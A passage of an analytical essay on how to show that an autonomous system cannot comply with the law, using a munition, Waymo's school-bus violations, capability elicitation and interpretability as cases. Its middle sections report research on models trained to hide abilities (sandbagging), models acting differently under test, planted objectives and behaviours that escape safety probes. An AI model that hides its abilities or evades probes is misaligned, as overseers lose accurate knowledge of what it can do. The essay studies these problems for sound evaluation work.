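| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death before testers could say with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

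Fleets are now much bigger. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a filing by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, put the mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at about two million miles a week. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes a little over two and a half years. However, Waymo updates its software many times in such a period, and miles driven on an old version are, strictly, tests of a different system.

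The zero-failure test also often fails good systems. A munition that fails in 0.5% of encounters is well within a 1% tolerance, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. After one failure, its owners would need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to reach the same conclusion. A system that fails the test may therefore still be compliant, and a regulator who wants to prove non-compliance needs a different calculation.

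### Showing that a configuration fails

Suppose the munition fails in 10 of 200 trials. The observed rate is 5%, but this time the munition's defenders can plead bad luck. If the true rate were 1%, they would expect two failures, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in 25,000. To find the lowest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, the tester raises q until the chance of ten or more failures reaches 5%:

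Σ C(200, k) q^k (1 − q)^(200 − k) = 0.05, summed from k = 10 to k = 200.

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 200 trials fail. The solution is about 2.7%, so with 95% confidence this configuration fails more often than that and does not meet a 99% compliance threshold.

Six failures in 200 trials would have been enough to show that the system misses the threshold, but five is just too few. Even 200 trials without a failure are not enough to show that it meets the threshold. Any result from zero to five failures therefore leaves the question open, and a rule that has to be applied anyway must specify who loses in that case.

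Testers can rule out a bad configuration much more easily than a mediocre one. In town, 20% of the munition's encounters end unlawfully, and a few dozen trials would be enough to show that it fails too often. In open desert without supervision, it fails 2% of the time against a tolerated 1%, and a tester would need around 1,300 trials for a 90% chance of proving the difference.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 200 trials are ten scenes filmed twenty times each, one difficult scene could produce all ten failures, and the evidence is closer to one failure in ten than to ten in 200. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who checks the count after every trial and stops once it looks high enough to fail the system will reject far more than 5% of acceptable systems. Accident records are vulnerable to this problem because people often start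 counting when something has just gone wrong.

### Many configurations

The incapacity claim covers every permitted configuration, so a regulator has to test each one. These tests don't need to be made stricter to allow for their number, although multiple tests usually do, because each adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the regulator lists twenty configurations and will declare that all of them fail only if each one fails its own test at the 5% level. If even one configuration complies, the declaration is wrong, but the regulator can make it only if that configuration wrongly fails its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The chance of a wrong declaration is therefore also at most 5%, however long the list. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

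A manufacturer that tests twenty configurations and declares the best one compliant has no such protection. If all twenty sit just above the tolerated failure rate, each has nearly a 5% chance of a clean run by luck, and the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 64%. The manufacturer can bring the overall risk back to 5% by requiring 597 clean trials of each configuration instead of 299. It can use fewer trials by picking the winner from a first round and then putting only that configuration through 299 fresh trials.

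The regulator's difficulty is that the tests together have low statistical power, meaning they are unlikely to prove the claim even if it is true. If all twenty configurations do fail, and each test has a 90% chance of showing it, all twenty tests will show it only about 12% of the time. Larger samples can fix this.

Testing more samples does not help if a configuration is missing from the list. Ten two-position switches already give 1,024 configurations, and for a system that takes written instructions the number has no practical limit. The regulator could test configurations chosen at random. If 299 of them all fail, and the tests are error-free, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all configurations comply. But the incapacity claim requires that none do. A safe with a million possible combinations would very probably stay locked after 299 random guesses, but someone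 who had the right combination could still open it. Engineers who configure a weapon are closer to that person than to someone guessing at random, since they look for the rare setting that works.

The regulator needs a reason from outside the tests to extend a finding from the listed configurations to all of them. The heat sensor's inability to register a white flag is such a reason, but there is seldom a comparable one for a trained model given a written instruction.

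### When the test differs from the use

The definition of p(c) refers to the situations a system would meet in use, but a test measures the failure rate in the situations the testers chose, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the munition fails in 0.1% of encounters by day and in 10% at dusk. If 2% of the test encounters are at dusk, the overall failure rate in testing is about 0.3%. An army that then fights 30% of its engagements at dusk will see a rate of about 3.1%. More trials with the same mix would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 3.1%.

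Testers who know that dusk matters can measure the two rates separately and weight them by expected use. They cannot do this for a condition they never thought of, or for an enemy who changes tactics after the test. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because testers often pick hard cases on purpose. Ten failures in 200 hand-picked ambushes do not show that a munition fails 5% of the time in ordinary use, and may not even show that it misses a 99% threshold. Separately, a poorly set up test can cause failures of its own.

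*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, describes a test in Austin, Texas. The school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes in early December 2025, after the company's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that another two or three violations followed. Even if every run was perfect, four hours could hardly have produced the 2,995 clean trials that a 0.1% tolerance requires, and a parking lot lacks conditions the cars meet in use, such as oncoming traffic on a four-lane road.

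### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule by stopping or slowing for a bus and then setting off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

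On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, prompted by a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September while children were getting off. The agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, given how many miles the fleet was driving. Cameras on school buses in Austin had already been recording some.

In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place, and the lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion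 was premature, because Waymo installed the fix car by car between 5 and 17 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dated the last of the 19 to 14 November. Some or all of the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the old software.

The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which registered the update it had finished installing in November and included no new repair. The recall report listed 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

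Later passings are better evidence about the repair. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 19 December another drove through an oncoming lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. School Transportation News reported that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave it as 23 at the end of the month. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passings since May 2025.

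One of the January passings happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

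The NTSB later added a 25 March passing incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the filing, noted that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The query can lead to a new recall, but NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

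The record contains a good deal of information about what went wrong but very little about how often. The failure rate is the number of violations divided by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that second number, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The Austin counts come from bus cameras that capture offenders, so they do not include the cars that waited properly. By the method used above for the munition, 19 violations prove a failure rate above 1% only if Waymo's cars met fewer than about 1,240 stopped buses in Austin during those twelve weeks, or roughly 100 a week. Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. If 200 a week were in Austin, the failure rate would be about 0.8%, which is within a 1% tolerance but far outside a 0.1% one.

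He also said Waymo was confident of doing better than human drivers around school buses. That may well be true, since Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers, but checking it requires the same missing number. Doing better than human drivers would not establish compliance unless the law tolerated failures at the human rate.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. Most incidents could therefore have come after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. In Austin the district counted 19 passings in the first twelve weeks or so and about five in the next eight weeks, some of which were holidays. The rate appears to have fallen, but the numbers are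 too small to be sure.

### Failure after a repair

Even a finding that the repair failed would not show that Waymo's cars are incapable of obeying the school-bus law. It would show that one more configuration falls short, and the record suggests several others that might not. According to the recall report, earlier software had the feature for making way but not this particular fault, which appeared only with the August release. The car might not have passed the bus on 12 January if the assistant had answered correctly, or if the car had been required to wait until the stop arm folded away.

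The district proposed another configuration, in which the cars would stay off the road during hours it chose. This would have left them almost sixteen hours of service a day and removed most of their encounters with school buses. Waymo declined, but a regulator that could impose this restriction would have difficulty arguing that the cars had no lawful use.

Repeated failure to fix something is evidence that it is hard to fix, and perhaps that it cannot be fixed. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attempts were. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a fault is equally likely to be repairable or not, and that a competent attempt at a repairable fault succeeds 60% of the time. After one failed attempt, the probability that the fault cannot be repaired rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. After three independent failures, it is 94%. If each attempt had only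 a 10% chance of fixing a repairable fault, three failures would raise the probability to just 58%. And if all three attempts relied on the same mistaken diagnosis, the second and third would add almost no evidence.

This calculation also assumes that the same fault keeps recurring, which is uncertain in Austin. Waymo's repair changed how the software weighs making way for a bus against waiting for it. The January car had stopped and was waiting for an answer when a person gave it the wrong one, so the repair may have worked as intended and left a different weakness in place. NHTSA's definition of the system under investigation includes related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its driving, which seems to cover the link to Michigan. By that definition, the system failed again after its repair. If the system is only the software in the car, its failure on 12 January was acting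 on the wrong answer.

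## Whether a failure belongs to the model or to the test

A test never runs a trained model on its own. The result also depends on how the request is worded, the software that handles inputs and answers, and the limit on computing time. When the system fails, the cause may be in the model's weights or in any of these conditions. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for trying to get the best performance out of a model, either by changing these conditions or by training the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and what it can do when better elicited.

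This gap matters directly for the incapacity claim. Let T be the configurations that testers have tried, usually a small part of the set C of permitted ones. Then

elicitation gap = (highest p(c) in C) − (highest p(c) in T).

Suppose the best configuration anyone has tried acts lawfully in 93% of situations, and the compliance threshold is 99%. If the best possible configuration scores at least six points higher and is also useful enough, the claim that the system is inherently incapable of compliance is false. Nobody can measure the gap between the two configurations directly, because that would require already knowing the best possible one. Evaluators can only look at how large the gap was in past cases, and at how often their methods find abilities they know are there.

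### How elicitation works

The easiest method is to change the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who writes in the wrong tone could therefore underestimate the model's ability.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested models after applying methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Putting five solved questions before the test question, or rewording it in simple ways, could raise the models' accuracy more than tenfold.

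Tools can help even more. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes how the model played puzzle games when it could run its own code in a sandbox. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

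More computation means either longer reasoning before each answer or more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that models with only their initial training can match or beat versions that were trained further, provided both get enough attempts. The later training seems to have made right answers more frequent, but the earlier models could already produce many of them.

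Repeated attempts help with compliance only if something can pick out the right answer before it takes effect. A mathematician can discard 99 bad proofs and keep the good one, but if a munition hits a bus on its first attempt, a correct second attempt does not make the first compliant.

Fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples, is the most powerful of these methods and the hardest to interpret, because it changes the weights. Success after fine-tuning can refute the incapacity claim only if the rules permit retraining. Otherwise, it only suggests that the ability was already present and easy to bring out, perhaps with some prompt.

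A prompt can supply an ability instead of revealing it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but could not include a French–English dictionary. This distinction matters less for the incapacity ban. If the rules let an army load a map of hospitals into its munition, and the munition then avoids hitting hospitals, it complies even though the map supplied the knowledge.

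### The same model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the goal and how the game works by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a score of 70% does not mean the model solved 70% of the games.

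The scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that carries each game to the model and returns its moves. OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters.

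OpenAI's engineers switched on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other replaces old history with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

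ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It later began publishing two scores for each model, one on its standard harness and one with an adapter that allows the provider's own way of managing long conversations. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so with the adapter, and scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which gives a similar pair of scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

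| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's published figures for GPT-6 Astra also separate the effect of the harness from that of computation. On the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though oddly it was higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting. A tester who had only turned up the reasoning effort would have seen the score climb and level off, and might well have concluded that the model could score no higher than about 63%.

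Both harnesses are legitimate because they serve different purposes. ARC Prize wants to compare models under one minimal interface, and under it Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The incapacity claim is about the best permitted configuration, so the adapter's score is the relevant one, provided the users could have the adapter. A weapon's users might not have that option. If a munition's onboard computer has too little memory to keep a long history, a laboratory score that depends on that history has no counterpart in C.

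### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple drew a much more general conclusion from a set of failures. They compared standard models with models that write out long reasoning before answering, using puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The paper concludes that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds of model meet the same fundamental limitation.

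*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, argues that the tests could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". Its human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, and the longer lists would not fit into a single answer from the models of the time. A person who knew the rule but ran out of paper would fail in the same way. The reply suggests accepting other forms of solution. A short program that prints the moves is one obvious candidate.

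The other objection is that some of the test's puzzles had no solution. In one type of puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river without anyone being left in forbidden company. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the test included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure, so even a perfect solver would have got zero on them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* therefore recommends checking that a puzzle has a solution before using it in a test.

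These objections do not explain every failure. A reasoning model in the Apple study also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only eleven moves. So some of the failures did belong to the models, though these were models from early 2025, working without code and answering in one prescribed form.

Later models make the general conclusion very hard to defend. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal mentions, among the year's results, that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Neither result tested a model on Apple's puzzles. Any model will still fail at some size of puzzle, but so will people and pocket calculators. The evidence never supported a stronger claim about what such models are inherently unable to do.

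### Measuring how good an elicitation method is

One way to test a search is to hide something and see whether it finds it. Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability in small language models. A password brought the ability back, so the researchers knew that it was there and how strong it was. They then tried to recover it without the password.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the other branches.

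The method was much less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the recovered performance was often well below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, because the model's visible performance was so poor that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

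This is fairly encouraging for compliance, because people can usually supply examples of lawful behaviour. Labelled pictures of ambulances, for instance, are easy to find. Examples of proportionality judgements are harder to supply, because it is not obvious who would write the reference answers.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with larger models and a team of testers who did not know which models had a hidden ability. In the final round there were two such models, called Cedar and Oak. Training on one correct example from the relevant test fully restored the performance of both. Other methods did worse:

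- Prompting was unreliable.
- Training on a different task worked for Cedar but hardly at all for Oak.
- Training the models to stop refusing requests improved neither of them and usually lowered their scores.

The testers recovered Oak's ability only after the exercise was over. Oak underperformed on a single test, which involved cybersecurity tools, and in the 80 person-hours they had for this stage, the testers did not manage to set up training for tasks that use tools. The method eventually worked on both models, but the team got it to work on only one before the exercise ended. A regulator who relies on a team's failed search needs to know how well that team can search within its budget and deadline.

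### How much a failed attempt proves

The elicitation power of a method is the share of capable models on which it brings out the ability. Call it w, and let π be the probability, before the attempt, that the model is incapable. If an incapable model always fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability of incapacity after one failed attempt:

P(incapable | failure) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − w)).

The second term in the denominator is the probability that the model is capable and the method fails to detect it. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is incapable. If the method has a power of 80%, a failure raises that probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 56%. With a power of 95% it rises to 83%, and with a power of 99% it rises to 96%.

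The starting probability matters just as much. Few weapons have no lawful use, so 20% may be too high. If the regulator starts at 2%, a failure by a method with 95% power raises the probability only to 29%.

Elicitation power is itself a rate, so testers have to estimate it the same way as a failure rate. Two successes out of two are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any power above 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. At a power of 22%, a failed attempt raises the regulator's probability that the model lacks the ability from 20% to just 24%. To show at the same confidence that a method has a power of at least 95%, its developers would need 59 successes in a row on models known to have the ability. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, some of them without hidden abilities, and say that this is too few for statistical guarantees.

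Even 59 successes would show only how well the method works on the kind of model the researchers prepared. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities that go unnoticed for natural reasons may be less prominent in a model than the ones they hid, and so harder to bring out. In a small experiment, recovering an ability took two to four times as many examples when it had been hidden throughout the model's training rather than disguised afterwards. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning, and both of their underperforming models came from the same original model. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave differently than it does in use, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a failure.

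As with failed repairs, further failures add much evidence only if they are independent. Two independent failures at 80% power would raise the regulator's confidence from 20% to 86%, but the case of Oak gives reason to doubt independence. Prompting, training on other tasks and training against refusals all failed on Oak, and a regulator who counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would have become very confident of something false.

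### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

The opposite worry is that fine-tuning gives a model an ability it did not have before, and testers wrongly conclude that the ability was there all along. The results for Oak suggest that this happens. The password raised its score on the cybersecurity test by 13 percentage points, but training on one example raised it by 35. Two models with nothing hidden also gained ten points each on some tests. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

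This also affects the calculation above, which assumed that incapable models always fail. If training enables 30% of them to pass, then at 80% power a failure raises the regulator's probability that the model is incapable from 20% to 47%, instead of 56%. More importantly, a success no longer shows that the model was capable before the training. This doesn't matter if retraining is permitted, because the army can then have the retrained munition whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

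Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model's ability is hidden or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the training put into the model. If a model gives the correct label a probability q, encoding that label using the model's predictions takes −log₂ q bits. A model that guesses evenly between two labels needs one bit for each label, while a model that gives the correct label a probability of 93% needs about a tenth of a bit.

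Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the i-th training label, computed just before the model trains on it, and let L be the average cost of a new label once training is over. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Two hypothetical models both start at one bit per label and finish at 0.1. The first drops to 0.1 after five examples, so its total is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 2,000 examples, so its total is about 900 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the examples can have supplied very little of the information the first model uses.

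A low figure is not conclusive, though. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can sometimes settle many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. If a model has learned two ways of sorting vehicles and all that is missing is which one the user wants, one picture may supply that. The measure also depends on the training procedure. The paper gives definitions, proofs and small worked models, but no number of bits above which a regulator could call an ability new.

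### Removed knowledge and knowledge that was never there

Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, offers a cleaner way to tell revealing an ability from teaching it. Some methods change the weights, for instance by training the model to do badly on the unwanted material or to answer that it does not know. Others leave the weights alone and interfere with the input, the internal computation or the output. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that this second group may suppress the visible answers while leaving the underlying representation intact. The first group again involves inferring inability from failure, since it rests, according to the same paper, on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions show what knowledge is left.

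*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to test whether unlearned knowledge is still in a model's weights. Suppose a model has been made to unlearn the birthdays of a hundred people. The tester fine-tunes it on fifty of the birthdays and then asks for the other fifty. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the answers. If it now gets them right, they were still in the weights. For facts that models had learned in their original training, this fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the unlearning methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

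Doshi and Stickland got a similar result with even less help. They trained treated models on data unrelated to the removed knowledge, and performance returned almost to its old level. A regulator who tested one of these models soon after treatment would have found an apparent inability that a little ordinary further training could undo.

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the filtered subject. That was more than ten times as much as models had withstood when existing methods were applied after training. The filtering did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

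This is much better evidence of a real inability than a low test score. Like the heat sensor's inability to detect a white flag, it also applies to configurations nobody has tried, because no prompt can elicit a fact the model never learned. Developers could use such evidence to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

However, a system built around these weights does not necessarily have the same inability. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. If C includes a search tool, the whole system may be capable.

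Filtering training data also works best on facts that nobody could deduce, but lawful conduct depends more on skills, which can carry over from other material. A munition trained without pictures of ambulances might still avoid attacking one, because its training included many pictures of delivery vans and an ambulance looks more like a van than a tank.

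## What the model's internals can show

Tests and elicitation give evidence only about the configurations that someone has tried, but a model's weights often stay the same across configurations. If an inspector could show that nothing in a munition's vision model separates civilians from combatants, the finding would also apply to places and supervision schemes that nobody had tested. Interpretability, the study of how a trained model turns inputs into outputs, might one day supply such findings. So far, its methods are much better at showing that a model contains something than that it lacks it.

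A model works through an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Anyone who has the weights can record all the activations, but working out what they mean is hard.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. Suppose engineers film 1,000 people, half of them combatants, run the vision model on every image and record the activations at one layer as a vector h. A linear probe computes

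w · h + b

and answers "combatant" if the result is positive. Training chooses the vector w and the constant b. If the probe is right about 95% of new images, that layer contains information that separates the two groups. The researcher has to name the property in advance and supply labelled examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

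h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and aᵢ is how active it is. For any one input, almost all the aᵢ are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A newer, related method, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the dictionary with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words.

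Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a language model with a substitute made of features and trained to copy the original's intermediate results. They could then graph which features influenced which for a single prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter.

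All these methods only read activations. An intervention changes them while the model runs, for example by deleting a feature or adding a direction to h, and the researcher observes how the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when researchers amplified a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

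### Showing that a distinction is present

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a wide enough network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can also support an accurate linear probe. In the paper's simulation, a probe recovered a point's two coordinates almost perfectly from the activations of a random network with about 100 units, and did no better on a trained network.

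The networks can be told apart by reversing the prediction and using the two coordinates to predict the activations. In networks of 1,024 units, the coordinates explained over 99% of the variation in activations for one trained with a penalty on large weights and roughly 20% for a random one. Six vision models trained on real images fell between a random network and one organised around the properties in question. A probe that finds combatants in a munition's activations may therefore be relying on information that was already in the pixels and that the munition itself never uses.

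Intervening on a model's features can test whether the model uses them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two language models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers found features whose strongest examples named the objective outright. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, their measure of the planted behaviour fell from 1.000 to 0.000. This is good evidence that the features drive the behaviour. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so the experiment doesn't show much about how well the method would find an unknown objective.

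Engineers could test the munition in the same way, by showing it an image of a combatant, pushing the model's activations towards the civilian side of the probe's boundary, and checking whether the munition holds fire. If it does so consistently, and pushes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the model very probably represents the distinction between combatants and civilians and uses it.

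This evidence helps the munition's defenders because it makes it harder to argue that the munition is inherently unable to tell the two groups apart. It doesn't prove compliance, since the munition may use the distinction and still get it wrong too often. A regulator trying to show inherent inability would need evidence that the munition doesn't use the distinction.

### Why a failed probe shows so little

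Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers first probed for the wrong feature. The researchers had trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and wanted to know whether it represented the board. Probes for white and black stones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A munition might likewise store whether a person is carrying a rifle or moving with a unit, but nothing that matches the label "combatant".

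The information may also have a shape that a linear probe handles badly. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A more flexible probe can detect such shapes, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful one may succeed because of its own capacity rather than anything in the model, so its success may not show that the model contains the information. If a powerful probe fails despite having enough data to learn from, that is stronger evidence that the information is absent than a simple probe's failure would be.

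A probe's failure to find something in a model often doesn't show that it is absent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) traces failures to a weak signal, too few samples or an unsuitable geometry. Only the first is evidence about what the model contains, and a weak signal is still present. Nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones on real activations with the number of samples typical of an audit.

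A model may not compute some information until a task requires it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would avoid ingredients such as soy sauce and sugar in a given dish. A baseline that ignored the dish scored about 77%. The best probe of the model's activations scored 83.8%, but asking the model scored 87.8%. The probes read the activations at the prompt, whereas the model does further computation before answering a question. The extra four points could come from information the probes missed or from information the model worked out only when asked.

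More generally, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can escape every efficient probe.

### How much current explanations leave out

An inspector with a complete account of a model's computation could check whether a distinction appears in it. Current accounts are far from complete. The largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that were easy for the original.

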